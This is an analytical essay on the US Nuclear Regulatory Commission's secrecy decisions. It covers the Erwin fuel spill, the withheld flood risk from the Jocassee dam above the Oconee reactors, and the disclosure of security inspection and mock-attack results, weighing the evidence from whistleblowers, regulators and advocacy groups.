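Nuclear Fuel Services, the company that had the accident, also helped to determine how secret the NRC's account of it would be. In May 2007 the commissioners held a closed meeting with the company and asked who had decided to mark some of the material. According to the NRC's transcript, Michael Weber, a senior official, answered that the staff had used material the company had already marked under Energy Department guidance. There is no sign that the company did this to hide the spill, and its executive vice president, Timothy Lindstrom, later said it would push to publicise any similar event. But a company could follow the guidance correctly, with no intent to hide anything, and still keep its own violations secret.

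Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield could not see why the marking covered the NRC's enforcement process. In an excerpt in Facing South's *More revelations about Nuclear Fuel Services Inc* (2007), he said it was hardly "a national secret" that the company worked for the Navy. Edward McGaffigan, who had voted for the looser screening test in 2004, said at the same meeting that keeping information from terrorists was "entirely separate" from dealing with an event that could have killed a worker. Luis Reyes, whom Klein listed among the officials involved in the 2004 policy, said the pendulum had perhaps swung too far.

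### The reversal of August 2007

On June 22 the Commission told its staff, in a memorandum from Vietti-Cook, to reconsider the criteria with Naval Reactors. On August 31, in its decision on staff paper SECY-07-0129, it overturned the 2004 policy. The NRC announced in *NRC to Release Documents Regarding Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies* (2007) that staff would black out sensitive passages in future documents, and in key documents dated January 1, 2004 or later, and release the rest.

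About 1,900 documents from that period were not public. The Commission ordered the release of only a subset, including licensing actions, orders, inspection reports and enforcement actions, and expected the work to last until May 2008. The main practical argument for the blanket rule is that stamping everything takes almost no time, while editing hundreds of reports took months. *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency*, a 2008 NRC background paper, reports that the staff finished the work.

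The decision did less for the older files. Most of the 1,740 documents that the NRC had pulled from its archive in 2004 must have been written before that year, and the NRC did not promise in its announcement to restore them. OMB Watch, a group that campaigned for open government, pointed out in *NRC to Release Documents on Spill* that the change applied to only two facilities and did not change the rules for reactors. The NRC did at least address the question it had overlooked in 2004, how the marking applied to hearing rights under Section 189, in *Expectations for FCSS Staff on Official Use Only Policy* (2007), which it released that December.

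### The rule the NRC already had

Dingell praised the Commission for adopting the policy it used for all its other licensees, but that policy had failed too. While preparing the release, the staff found 60 licensing actions and six orders that they had withheld and could now publish. Some of these concerned other fuel plants, and the staff had relied on the 2005 guidance on Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information as well as the 2004 policy. Ordinary screening would therefore not have reliably protected the right to a hearing.

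An older regulation, 10 CFR 2.390, makes the NRC's final records on licensing and violations public unless officials weigh the interests of whoever wants secrecy and find a compelling reason to withhold them. It has exceptions for matters such as classified information and trade secrets. Under this rule, Naval Reactors could have argued for withholding particular passages, and the NRC would have had to weigh that argument for each document. Residents of Erwin could then have read an edited inspection report in June 2006, three months after the spill, and the order in February 2007, while they still had 20 days to ask for a hearing.

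## Why was the risk from a dam above the Oconee reactors withheld?

The secret policy under which the NRC hid the Erwin spill covered only two fuel plants. At the Oconee Nuclear Station in South Carolina, NRC staff relied on the agency's general 2004 guidance for power reactors to withhold information about a flood risk. If the Jocassee Dam upstream failed, the water could cut off the cooling of three reactors at once. The NRC described the problem in a public report in 2006 but began withholding its letters about it in 2007. It released many of them after FOIA requests and a lawsuit, then blacked out or withdrew some of them again in 2024.

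### The dam, the reactors and the wall

Duke Energy built the reactors and the dams above them as a single project in the early 1970s. Jocassee is an earth and rock dam 385 feet high. Its lake normally holds about 1.16 million acre-feet of water, enough to cover 1,800 square miles a foot deep. The reactors stand 11 miles downstream beside a second, lower dam called Keowee, whose turbines supply the plant's emergency electricity. Every other American nuclear plant has diesel generators for this purpose, according to *NRC Relicensing Crisis at Oconee Nuclear Station* (Mitman, 2021). Jeffrey Mitman worked on Oconee as an NRC risk analyst and wrote the report after retiring, for two groups opposing the renewal of the plant's licences.

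Duke later added a Standby Shutdown Facility, a separate building with its own pumps and diesel generator, which could cool all three reactors if a fire or sabotage disabled the main equipment. In 1983 the company calculated that a failure of Jocassee would put 4.71 feet of water on the site, and built walls averaging five feet high around the building's entrances. But Duke's 1992 study for FERC predicted a much deeper flood. If water came over the walls, the plant would lose its last means of cooling the reactors and the two pools of spent fuel.

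Before the plant opened, Duke persuaded the government that the dam could not credibly fail. Mitman writes that the company has repeated this view since, and cites a letter it sent the NRC in September 2008. This is an opponent's summary of Duke's position, but it is consistent with the company's flood studies, because an owner can calculate the effects of an accident for emergency planning without expecting the accident to happen.

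Estimates of the dam's yearly chance of failing have varied widely. A 1984 industry study of Oconee's accident risks put it at between 1.4 and 2.3 in 100,000, excluding failures caused by earthquakes and overtopping. A 2010 NRC evaluation put it at about 2 in 10,000, roughly ten times higher. Lawrence Criscione, an NRC risk engineer who later objected to the secrecy, used 2.8 in 10,000. Over 20 years of operation, the chance of failure would be between 1 in 3,600 and 1 in 2,200 using the industry study's figures, and about 1 in 180 using Criscione's.

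Criscione also estimated that Oconee was ten times as likely to suffer a core meltdown as similar American plants. In September 2012 he told the NRC's chairman that a major release of radiation was 500 times as likely there, but five weeks later he told colleagues that the figure was about 100. He acknowledged that his knowledge was limited and came from reading files in ADAMS. The two figures differ enough that they are best treated as rough.

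### Public in 2006, withheld from 2007

The NRC found the problem with Oconee's flood wall by accident. In August 2003 workers opened a hole in the wall to run a temporary power cable, and nobody closed it until August 2005. The NRC inspector stationed at the plant cited Duke for poor work practices. Duke contested the citation, and while defending it the inspector came across documents suggesting that the wall was too low.

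Criscione told this history in an October 2012 email to officials of his union. The NRC later released the email with a covering note as Vrahoretis and Criscione (2012), *Guidance on Providing OUO to Congress*. The NRC had issued a "white" finding, the second-lowest of its four grades of seriousness, because Duke had known since 1993 that a five-foot wall would not withstand the 12 to 16 feet of water predicted if the dam failed. The agency published those figures in an inspection report dated April 28, 2006, and also published its correspondence with Duke about the finding.

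In 2007 the NRC's regional office asked headquarters for help, and the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation there took up the case. From then on the staff marked the letters "Official Use Only – Security-Related Information" and kept them out of the public library. A letter of August 15, 2008 asked Duke to explain how vulnerable the reactors were to a failure of the dam. According to Criscione, the word "security" appeared in that letter only in the marking.

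The staff had a case under their own rules. An attacker could learn from a predicted flood height what destroying the dam would achieve, so the figure met the 2004 test of whether information could reasonably be expected to be useful to an attacker. Even Criscione, the agency's strongest internal critic, wrote that the weight of the guidance in 2007 favoured withholding.

Criscione objected to the lack of follow-up. The guidance allowed staff to rely on their own judgement until someone had assessed the threat in more detail, but he found no sign that anyone had done so in the next five years. He also quoted its advice that better security sometimes makes more sense than secrecy. He proposed that whenever the agency withholds information about an important safety problem on the basis of staff judgement, it should have to properly study the security risk. That seems a sensible rule, because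 it would let officials act cautiously at first but require them to check later whether the caution was justified.

### Deadlines that moved out of sight

On June 22, 2010, the NRC sent Duke a Confirmatory Action Letter, which records what a company has agreed to do about a safety problem. Duke was to have adequate flood protection in place by November 30, 2011. That deadline slipped, even though Fukushima's reactors flooded nine months after the letter was sent.

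Duke's list of planned defences was due in November 2010, but the NRC gave the company six more months. Duke sent the list on April 29, 2011, seven weeks after the tsunami, and proposed to finish the work 30 months after the NRC and FERC had approved the plans, which Criscione estimated would be mid-2014. The NRC then merged the problem into its general programme of improvements after Fukushima, and the date moved to 2017. In September 2012 the NRC insisted that the work be finished by 2016 at the latest. There may have been good engineering reasons for some of the delay, since Duke needed two regulators to approve the work. But the public could not ask about those reasons, because the deadline and the letters that changed it were not public.

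Some NRC employees objected inside the agency. Melanie Galloway, the deputy director of the reactor office's risk division, filed a formal "non-concurrence" in April 2009, saying the office was taking the wrong approach. Mitman filed another in January 2011, when the agency was about to accept Duke's calculation of the flood (Mitman 2011, *Non-Concurrence Process*).

Duke had assumed a "sunny day" failure, with the lake at its normal full level of 1,110 feet above sea level, although the NRC had asked it in 2009 to test other levels. Mitman argued that a storm could raise the lake to about 1,122 feet, or over the top of the dam if the spillway gates jammed. Higher water would make the dam more likely to fail and the flood larger and faster. The NRC's engineering division answered that a severe storm and an independent dam failure were very unlikely to coincide. Mitman replied that nobody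 had calculated the probability of such storms, and that the dam had never been tested at those levels. His reply is persuasive, because the storm would put more load on the dam, so the two events would hardly be independent.

Mitman did not object to the secrecy at first. He told his managers that he had "no problems" with an Official Use Only marking on his dissent, and the completed form records that he wanted it to stay non-public. He complained about the secrecy later, when he was helping outside groups that needed the documents.

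### The redacted report of March 2012

In July 2011 Richard Perkins, an engineer in the NRC's research office, finished a report on what would happen to nuclear plants if upstream dams failed. It covered Oconee and plants in Nebraska, Minnesota and Tennessee, among others. He concluded that such floods posed a "larger than expected risk" and that the NRC should investigate further, which it did.

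Perkins and his colleagues spent about a year getting the report through review. According to Criscione, the longest delay came from the reactor office, which wanted to remove some passages, including Duke's prediction of how soon the reactor cores would melt after the dam broke. The report was an internal document for NRC managers, who had to decide whether the problem deserved a full investigation. The research staff won the dispute, and the managers received the report largely intact.

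Officials did not agree about the public version either. On July 27, 2011, William Ruland, a senior manager who helped to screen the report, told a colleague in an email that he thought the agency's security office had already cleared the issue and its documents for release, and had written a memo saying so. The NRC later released the email under FOIA. But in February 2012 the agency decided to black out anything in the public version that came from a document marked as security-related. Under this rule, the markings that staff had put on Duke's letters from 2008 onwards also applied to a later report about safety, and no one had to ask again whether a given sentence would help an attacker.

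The NRC published the edited report on March 6, 2012, and said that it "did not identify any immediate safety concerns". Criscione listed three kinds of information that the agency had removed:

- its estimate of how often a dam like Jocassee would fail, which was based on natural causes and construction faults and did not consider sabotage;
- Duke's timetable for a meltdown, which he thought anyone could roughly work out from what had happened at Fukushima;
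- anything that showed how close a dam was to a nuclear plant, which people could see on an online map.

He is clearly right about the maps, and RAND's study of federal data supports him. The timetable is a harder case because it shows how long operators would have to respond, but outsiders could use the same number to judge whether Duke's emergency measures could work. Criscione thought the edited report still contained what terrorists needed to choose a target. "What the Union of Concerned Scientists needs to evaluate our performance was redacted", he wrote.

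On September 14, 2012, Perkins complained to the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates misconduct at the agency. According to HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims* (2012), his letter alleged that officials had falsely cited security to justify withholding passages. He suggested they might have done so "because it will embarrass the agency", since the passages showed how long the NRC had known about the problem without acting.

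The NRC had claimed three grounds for the redactions: commercial confidentiality, harm to a private or governmental interest, and danger to life. Its spokesman, Eliot Brenner, told HuffPost that it had coordinated "necessary redactions" with the Department of Homeland Security, FERC and the Army Corps of Engineers. But an unnamed NRC engineer told HuffPost that Homeland Security had approved the report's release without redactions. Lochbaum (2012), in *Is NRC Hiding an American Fukushima?*, reported the same from sources he described as reliable. Both accounts could be true, because the NRC could have consulted Homeland Security without following its advice. None of the three agencies it said it consulted released its side of the exchange at the time.

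Perkins's charge about motive is harder to support. The NRC had published the wall's height and the predicted flood in 2006, so some evidence that it had known of the risk for years was already public. The markings on the 2008 letters and the February 2012 rule explain most of the redactions without any plan to avoid embarrassment. Still, whatever their intent, officials withheld the information that would have shown the agency was acting slowly.

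### Guards or silence

Criscione wrote to the NRC's chairman, Allison Macfarlane, on September 18, 2012, and copied his letter to several congressional offices. His covering email, Criscione (2012), *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station Could Lead to Fukushima*, argues that the agency had confused safety with security. The documents discussed storms and hidden construction faults, and did not mention terrorism or sabotage. Engineers deal with those hazards by building in larger margins, such as a higher wall, whereas terrorism calls for measures such as guards and controls on who can approach the dam.

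He wrote that if the dam really was a tempting target, the NRC and the Department of Homeland Security should have secretly protected it within months of learning of the problem in 2006. If they had done so, they no longer needed to hide the safety problem, and if they had not, hiding it was "not the way to address a security threat".

One weakness in the argument is that guards can make an attack on a dam harder but cannot rule one out, so information about the consequences might still help someone decide whether to try. The NRC also did not have sole control over the dam's security, because FERC licensed the dam. But secrecy would not have reduced the damage from an attack that went ahead, while a higher wall would have protected the reactors whether a storm or a bomb had broken the dam. The longer the agency left the wall as it was, the less it could justify the secrecy as temporary.

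On October 15 Criscione asked the Senate's homeland security committee to check whether anyone had properly assessed the danger of an attack on Jocassee. He said he did not think the dam was a credible target but admitted he had no training in the subject.

By then the NRC was investigating how Criscione had shared the documents. His branch chief had been told to file a security incident report because Criscione had sent Official Use Only papers to Congress and to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers. An official ordered Criscione to stop. The law protects a federal employee's right to give information to Congress, but NRC policy required a "need to know", and Criscione could not find out whether a Senate aide had one. He also could not safely share quotes from the 2010 letter with his own union, because the staff had marked the whole letter without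 showing which paragraphs were sensitive. Greenpeace obtained the full report anyway, and HuffPost put it online in October.

### The NRC's legal grounds

The NRC gave its clearest legal defence for withholding the information in 2013, after Criscione requested its communication plan for the Oconee flood issue under FOIA. The agency withheld part of the plan under Exemption 7(F), which covers records compiled for law enforcement whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life. Criscione appealed, arguing that the plan had nothing to do with law enforcement and that the danger came from natural disasters and construction faults. On April 18, 2013, the NRC (2013) released more of the plan but withheld the rest, saying it might help terrorists or saboteurs.

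The NRC cited *Living Rivers v. Bureau of Reclamation* (2003), the Utah case about flood maps for the Hoover and Glen Canyon dams. The court ruled that the Bureau, which manages federal dams, could withhold the maps under Exemption 7(F) but not under Exemption 2. It reasoned that the maps could help an attacker choose a dam and estimate the destruction, putting people downstream at risk. The NRC also cited a 2012 ruling by a federal court in Washington. These cases helped the agency considerably because an Oconee flood prediction contains the same kind of information as a flood map. They mattered more after the Supreme Court narrowed Exemption 2 in 2011.

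Exemption 7 applies only to records compiled for law enforcement. The NRC's letter repeated Criscione's point about this requirement but answered only the part about danger. The agency may have considered its requests for information from Duke a form of enforcement, which would be a reasonable argument, but it did not argue this. *Living Rivers* was also a trial court decision, so judges elsewhere did not have to follow it.

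Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government whistleblowers, sued the NRC. PEER obtained the 2011 report and Criscione's letter to Macfarlane, and announced the release in *Flood Risk to Reactors Underestimated and Unaddressed*. The parties settled, so the court did not decide whether the NRC's use of Exemption 7(F) at Oconee was lawful.

### What the investigators concluded

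According to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Regulatory Crusader* (2017), the Inspector General investigated Criscione but not his complaint that the NRC had wrongly withheld information. Lochbaum writes that investigators gave Criscione a choice between resigning and having his case sent to the Justice Department. He did not resign, and the department declined to prosecute. The reason given on a form that the Union of Concerned Scientists obtained through FOIA was that he had committed no federal offence.

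This account comes from one of Criscione's supporters, but the outcome is easy to believe because the documents were neither classified nor SGI, and the NRC's internal policy on them carried no criminal penalty. It is less clear what the Inspector General thought of Perkins's complaint. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the homeland security committee, wrote to the Inspector General about Jocassee in December 2012. An NRC response to a FOIA request shows that Criscione was still asking for any reply in 2016, so any reply had apparently not been made public by then.

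Criscione also took his complaint about flood protection to the Office of Special Counsel, which can require an agency to investigate itself. The Office sent the results to the President on September 18, 2017. The letter (Office of Special Counsel, 2017) reports the NRC's findings that the agency had acted properly, that the risk from dam failures was very small, and that all 19 plants Criscione had named were carrying out measures against floods. The Office called these findings reasonable. But it also wrote that Criscione and the other experts had raised "serious concerns", and it encouraged the NRC to consider their comments, especially on the height of Oconee's flood barrier. The NRC had not interviewed four employees whom Criscione had suggested.

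*Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants*, an Office of Special Counsel news release about the same investigation, states in its subheading that the NRC found that 19 plants "failed to protect against the risk of flooding". That was Criscione's allegation, and the text below correctly reports that the NRC found it had acted appropriately. The subheading is probably a drafting mistake, but someone who read only that far would think the NRC had admitted the charge.

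Neither document deals with whether the NRC was right to withhold the information. The investigation was about the floods, so there seems to have been no public ruling on Perkins's original complaint that officials had misused security as a reason for redaction.

### What Duke built

In a 2011 Safety Evaluation, the NRC accepted a set of flood defences at Oconee as necessary to protect the public. It later lowered its estimate of how high the flood barrier needed to be, and in 2017 it told the Office of Special Counsel that several detailed assessments had shown the existing barrier to be adequate.

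Mitman says that Duke never fully carried out the 2011 measures, and that the NRC neither enforced them nor withdrew the evaluation. Duke's temporary plan was for workers to use two portable fire pumps to inject lake water into the plant's cooling equipment. In his 2011 dissent, Mitman questioned whether this would work with so much water rushing across the site. In 2017, Lochbaum described the wall as about seven feet tall, two feet higher than in the 2006 finding. Some work may have been done on it, or he may have been mistaken.

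The NRC may have been right that better calculations removed most of the problem. Early flood estimates often use pessimistic assumptions, and more detailed models can show that less water would reach a site. But the agency had accepted that the higher barrier was necessary, and Mitman, who knew the calculations well, still thinks the plant is unsafe. Outside engineers could help settle the question if they could compare the old figures with the new ones and see which assumptions had changed.

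Publicity did not force Duke to build the higher wall either. The main facts were public from late 2012, and much of the NRC's correspondence was public by 2015, but the agency still lowered its requirement. This weakens any claim that earlier disclosure would have fixed the problem. Disclosure might still have mattered between 2007 and 2012, when the NRC thought the wall was inadequate and repeatedly let the deadline slip.

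### The files that became secret again

In April 2024 the environmental groups Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club asked for a hearing on Duke's application to run Oconee for another 20 years. They argued that the NRC's draft environmental review misled the public about the dam, underestimated the effects of severe accidents and ignored climate change. Mitman wrote their expert report, using documents that Greenpeace and the Union of Concerned Scientists had obtained through FOIA.

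The licensing board, a panel of judges who hear such disputes for the NRC, held a public session on June 24, 2024. Three weeks later the agency's lawyers circulated a transcript with passages blacked out because they thought some of the discussion might be CEII, the category of withheld energy infrastructure data that FERC oversees. While they waited for FERC to decide, they asked the board for a protective order to control how the groups used the information.

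Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club objected in their *Response by Beyond Nuclear and Sierra Club to Joint Motion for Protective* (2024). They already had the documents, which the NRC itself had released, and they could not tell what the order covered because FERC had not made its decision. They feared the order would stop them from discussing facts they had lawfully obtained from public records. The board nevertheless issued two protective orders on August 19. According to *Notice of Appeal of LBP-25-01* (Curran, 2025), a brief by the groups' lawyer, the NRC's staff also took the groups' hearing request and Mitman's report off the public record and later posted edited versions.

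In November 2024 the staff applied the same treatment to older files. Criscione's 2012 email to Macfarlane and a legal brief from the groups' first challenge to the renewal now begin with a notice that they may contain CEII. The staff also edited Mitman's 2011 dissent, although they had listed it as already public in a June 2022 FOIA reply. They blacked out the depth of the flood, the height of the wall, and the times at which the reactor cores would melt and their containments would fail, but left in the lake levels and how quickly the water would reach the site. Hiding the wall's height seems particularly odd, because the NRC had published it in 2006 and Criscione had repeated it in the email to his union.

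The groups asked the board to order disclosure under the doctrine of official acknowledgement, which limits an agency's power to withhold what it has already released. Courts apply it if the requested information is as specific as the earlier release, matches it, and became public through an official and documented disclosure. The 2011 Safety Evaluation seems to meet these conditions easily, because the NRC had released the whole document under FOIA in April 2015.

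The NRC's side also had some support in the law. In December 2015, eight months after that release, Congress gave CEII its own exemption from FOIA, so a document that the agency could hardly withhold in April might have been exempt by then. The new exemption does not fully answer the groups' argument, because official acknowledgement can defeat even a valid exemption. But courts developed that doctrine in FOIA lawsuits, and a licensing board could reasonably doubt that it had to follow the doctrine. The board denied the motion and referred its ruling to the Commission.

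On January 17, 2025, the board also rejected the request for a hearing, and the groups appealed. The NRC renewed the licences on March 31 without waiting for the appeal, as its rules allow, and the reactors may now run until 2053 and 2054. The Commission issued its order on the appeal and the disclosure ruling on June 15, 2026, more than 14 months after the renewal.

The redactions probably did not affect whether the groups got a hearing, since the judges had the full documents and the groups had said that redactions need not affect the ruling. Residents and engineers outside the case did lose access. Any gain in security was probably small, as copies of the key documents had been on other websites for years. Someone planning to attack a dam would have little trouble getting those copies, though the NRC could argue that an official, searchable copy is more useful to an attacker than an old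 one on a campaign group's website. FERC's designations normally last five years, so the Oconee files could become public again around the end of 2029 unless FERC renews their designation.

Lochbaum predicted in 2017 that after Criscione's case, NRC managers "may think twice" before withholding information about dam safety. He had more success with fire protection records, which the agency withheld wholesale until the commissioners ended that practice in 2015. But that reform could not help with Oconee, because officials had read the Oconee documents and decided that the flood figures themselves were sensitive.

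## Did hiding inspection results make plant security better or worse?

The NRC withheld information about a safety problem at Oconee on security grounds. It has a stronger case for keeping its inspections of guards, fences and alarms secret, because a report on how a plant's defences failed could help an attacker choose a target. The agency published most of these findings until September 2001 and none between August 2004 and spring 2006, and it has released only outlines since. Plants now do far better in mock attacks than they did in the 1990s. But the NRC also tightened its requirements and carried out many more inspections after September 11, so the improvement doesn't show that secrecy helped.

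### The mock attacks of the 1990s

Before September 11, anyone could read about a plant's security violations on the NRC's website, see when inspectors would next visit, and compare the plant with similar ones. According to the NRC's 2008 paper on openness about security inspections, the agency withheld only details that needed protection, such as SGI. Fines were public too. In November 1988 the NRC fined the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania $50,000 because guards had slept on duty, according to a chronology that Three Mile Island Alert later sent to the NRC.

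The most demanding tests were force-on-force exercises. A team of mock attackers, using gear much like laser tag, tries to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment to cause a meltdown, while a shift of the plant's guards tries to stop them. In the 1990s the NRC ran these exercises at each plant about once every eight years, according to the first yearly report to Congress on plant security (Diaz 2006).

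By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and the mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of them, or 47 per cent. Lyman, who reports these figures, says the plants had strengthened their defences in advance, so they would probably have done worse on an ordinary day. The industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, and the NRC ended it that summer. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent in August, which several colleagues endorsed. When senior managers refused to change their minds, the dissenters went to the press, and the NRC restored the programme. Lyman was campaigning on plant security at the time, so he is not a neutral witness.

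According to Lyman, publicity saved the tests, but the industry wanted to end them because the results were embarrassing. An owner who expects the public to hear about a failure has a reason to hire better guards, but also to try to get rid of the test.

The rescue might not have lasted, because the plants' owners proposed running the exercises themselves while the NRC watched. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman writes that the NRC was about to adopt the plan when the September 11 attacks made it politically impossible. The NRC suspended the exercises after the attacks so that guards could concentrate on real threats, and restarted them in November 2004. In 2005 Congress required them at least once every three years.

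### The decision to publish nothing

Since April 2000, the NRC has graded plants under the Reactor Oversight Process, which covers seven areas, including security. Inspectors rate each finding green, white (Oconee's grade for its flood wall), yellow or red, in order of increasing seriousness. A company only has to correct a green finding, while the other colours bring extra scrutiny and, in the worst cases, an order to shut the plant. Companies also report figures on their own performance. The security figure measures how much of the time their intrusion alarms are working.

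In February 2004 the staff gave the commissioners six options for handling security within this system, ranging from full publication, as before the attacks, to removing security from the process. On March 29 the Commission decided to keep grading security but publish none of the results, and the staff carried this out in August. The NRC even withheld information on the industry's overall performance. The new policy reversed its 2002 decision to put inspection findings back online.

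There is a good argument for withholding a finding even after the weakness has been corrected. Suppose inspectors find that the fence alarms at one plant fail in thick fog. Once that plant has repaired them, publishing the finding would do the plant little harm, but an attacker could learn from it to try other plants in fog. NRC guidance from September 2005 relied on this reasoning. The argument is much less persuasive for a plant's colour grades or for national totals, which don't describe any weakness. The NRC could also warn the other plants privately and publish the finding once they had checked their own alarms.

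### What came back in 2006

In *Public Disclosure Options Within the Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2006), NRC staff told the commissioners that withholding security inspection results had made it hard to be open about security and had restricted public involvement in the agency's decisions. They proposed publishing the cover letters of security inspection reports.

The staff considered having each letter state that the NRC "neither confirms nor denies" having found deficiencies. They preferred to disclose whether inspectors had found any, and in which general area, such as access control. They estimated that this would take the work of one extra employee a year. Publishing edited reports after a plant had permanently fixed its weaknesses would have taken the work of about six, and the staff thought the editing would leave little of value.

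The staff thought an attacker could make little use of the letters, and expected them to give companies an extra incentive to improve. That expectation implies that the blackout had taken some pressure off the companies, but the staff gave no figures to show it.

The Commission approved the letters in April 2006 but kept them vague. According to *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released* (Smith, 2006), the letters would indicate whether inspectors had found problems and that the company had corrected or compensated for them, but would not describe the problems. Under the staff's plan, the NRC would withhold a letter while a plant had only a temporary fix for a serious weakness.

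That June, Diaz sent Congress the first annual report required by the Energy Policy Act of 2005. One part contained SGI and went only to people cleared to see it. The public part gave totals for the 14 months to the end of 2005: 134 inspections, including 23 mock attacks, and 107 findings, 99 of them of very low significance.

### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

In late March 2007 the NRC inspectors stationed at Peach Bottom received a letter from a former manager at Wackenhut, the contractor that supplied the plant's guards. He wrote on behalf of guards who feared retaliation, and said that guards worn out by overtime and 12-hour shifts were napping on duty while colleagues woke them to answer radio checks. He advised the NRC to investigate covertly, for example by putting cameras in the watchtowers and in the staging area, where guards not on patrol wait in case of an attack. He also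 asked the agency not to contact him or tell the plant's owner, Exelon, about the letter.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General later reconstructed what happened next. Staff in the NRC's regional office decided that the letter raised no immediate safety issue, and on April 30 they asked Exelon to investigate the allegations. Their request left out the trick with the radio checks and the suggestion to watch the staging area. NRC inspectors were examining the plant's security that same week, but nobody changed the inspection to look for sleeping guards. Exelon replied on May 30 that it could not substantiate the concerns, and the NRC closed the file in August.

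On September 10 a reporter from the television station WCBS told the regional office that he had a video of inattentive guards. One of the guards had filmed ten colleagues on four occasions between March and August. By September 20 the NRC had formed a special inspection team, which confirmed what the video showed. The team found that the guards' room was locked and a filing cabinet blocked the view into it, so supervisors could not make surprise checks. Exelon dismissed Wackenhut and began guarding the plant itself on November 1, according to a news story reposted by Three Mile Island Alert.

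The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, accused the regional office of being fully aware of the problems and ignoring them. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, POGO (2007) added that guards at the Beaver Valley and Indian Point plants had raised similar complaints. The Inspector General's account supports a milder charge, that the staff had the warning and left the company to check it. The staff had reasons to doubt the warning. The region had looked into earlier complaints about tired and sleeping guards at Peach Bottom in 2005 and had not substantiated them. An engineer also thought the warning letter contradicted itself, because it said guards had been seen asleep in towers where they were supposedly out of sight.

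In February 2008 the NRC published its own assessment, *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom*. The reviewers concluded that the staff had followed procedure on two of the letter's three concerns. The third concern was that Exelon's managers knew about the sleeping and did too little, and the reviewers thought the staff should have examined the company's answer more thoroughly. But they were not convinced that asking for more information would have exposed the problem before September.

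That last conclusion seems too generous. The former manager told the Inspector General that he could have named guards who would have confirmed the story if the NRC had contacted him. He had asked not to be contacted, and the staff were respecting that request. But the year before, his lawyer had asked the NRC to send any messages to the lawyer's office. The staff treated this as another reason not to contact him, though it might have been a way to reach him. According to POGO, the Inspector General called the region's handling "inconsistent".

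The 2004 decision did not cause this failure. The NRC keeps complaints confidential mainly to protect the people who make them, and would have done so before the attacks. Its inspectors also hadn't caught anyone asleep that spring, so even a full public report would have contained no such finding.

But the prospect of publicity does seem to have made the region take the warning more seriously. When staff met on September 10, they had not seen the video and knew only that a reporter said he had one. The March letter had given them much more detail, yet this time they judged the report a potentially significant safety issue the same day. The reporter's claim to have a recording must have had some influence, but he was also about to broadcast it.

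The two reviews also weaken the case for keeping the cover letters so vague. The NRC disclosed the radio checks, the locked room and the filing cabinet, which is much more detail than a cover letter may contain.

### What a neighbour still cannot find out

In July 2008 the NRC asked the public what other security information it should disclose. In Secrecy News' *NRC Proposes to Increase Openness on Security Info* (2008), Lochbaum attributed the request to Congress's anger over the Erwin spill. He had told Congress in 2003 that the agency was shutting the public out of security policy and even keeping people from expressing concerns.

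Disclosure today is still close to the 2006 arrangement. The NRC staged 33 mock attacks at 17 power plants and one fuel factory in 2025, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The guards won 30 of them. In one of the others, the attackers simulated destroying some of the equipment they targeted, and in two they simulated destroying all of it. People who live near one of the plants can read these totals but cannot learn whether their own plant lost.

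The plant's cover letter should tell her whether inspectors found a problem. A public table shows whether a plant has had any security finding worse than green, though not whether it was white, yellow or red. Neither would help her much, because the NRC graded every lost exercise from 2018 to 2025 as green. A plant whose guards failed to prevent a simulated meltdown would look the same as one with a minor lapse in its access controls.

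Green is a strange grade for such a result. One possible reason is that the NRC requires plants to fix significant weaknesses promptly and to take temporary measures until they do. Its staff also say that pauses and other artificial features can distort an exercise. Outsiders can't judge whether either reason applied to a particular defeat.

### Why the plants improved

The attackers won eight exercises from 2018 to 2025, an average of one a year. If the NRC inspected about 18 sites in each of those years, as it did in 2025, the guards lost at about 6 per cent of them. Lyman puts the recent failure rate at 5 to 10 per cent of plants a year and agrees that security has improved a great deal since the 1990s.

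This counts against any claim that owners neglect their guards as soon as the public stops seeing the results. It doesn't show that secrecy caused the improvement, because so much else changed. Diaz reported that the NRC spent about 40 staff-weeks a year on security inspections at reactors in 2000, not counting mock attacks, and about 400 in 2005. The NRC also ordered plants to add guards and patrols and to prepare for a stronger attack, and it began testing each plant every three years instead of every eight. Any of these changes could have affected security more than hiding the results.

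The tests may also differ in difficulty. The plants now face a larger assumed force, which would make winning harder. But the industry runs both teams of mock attackers, under the supervision of NRC inspectors and military advisers. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main trade association, runs one team, and the reactor owners Entergy and NextEra run the other.

The NRC has each plant's results, so it could test its staff's 2006 claim about incentives by checking, for example, whether plants corrected problems faster or repeated them less often after the cover letters appeared. This evidence would be imperfect because the letters reveal so little, but it would be better than comparing the 1990s with the present.

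### The 2026 changes

The NRC reduced the number of mock attacks it runs in each inspection from three to two in 2014, and to one in January 2026. With the 2026 change, it also began to look more closely at an exercise the plant runs itself.

The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (February 3, 2026) proposed going back to two exercises, held during a single visit. The staff argued that one exercise might end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. In early April the commissioners kept the number at one. They also decided that after the current three-year round ends in 2028, the NRC will stop running mock attacks and will instead observe a single exercise conducted by each plant. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the staff had not recommended this change.

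The commissioners approved most of the staff's other proposals. Two new procedures replace eight of the eleven that inspectors used for security, and the total inspection effort falls by about half. The overhaul also cuts safety inspections by about 38 per cent, and the law firm Morgan Lewis described it as the most substantial since the grading system began (Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026)).

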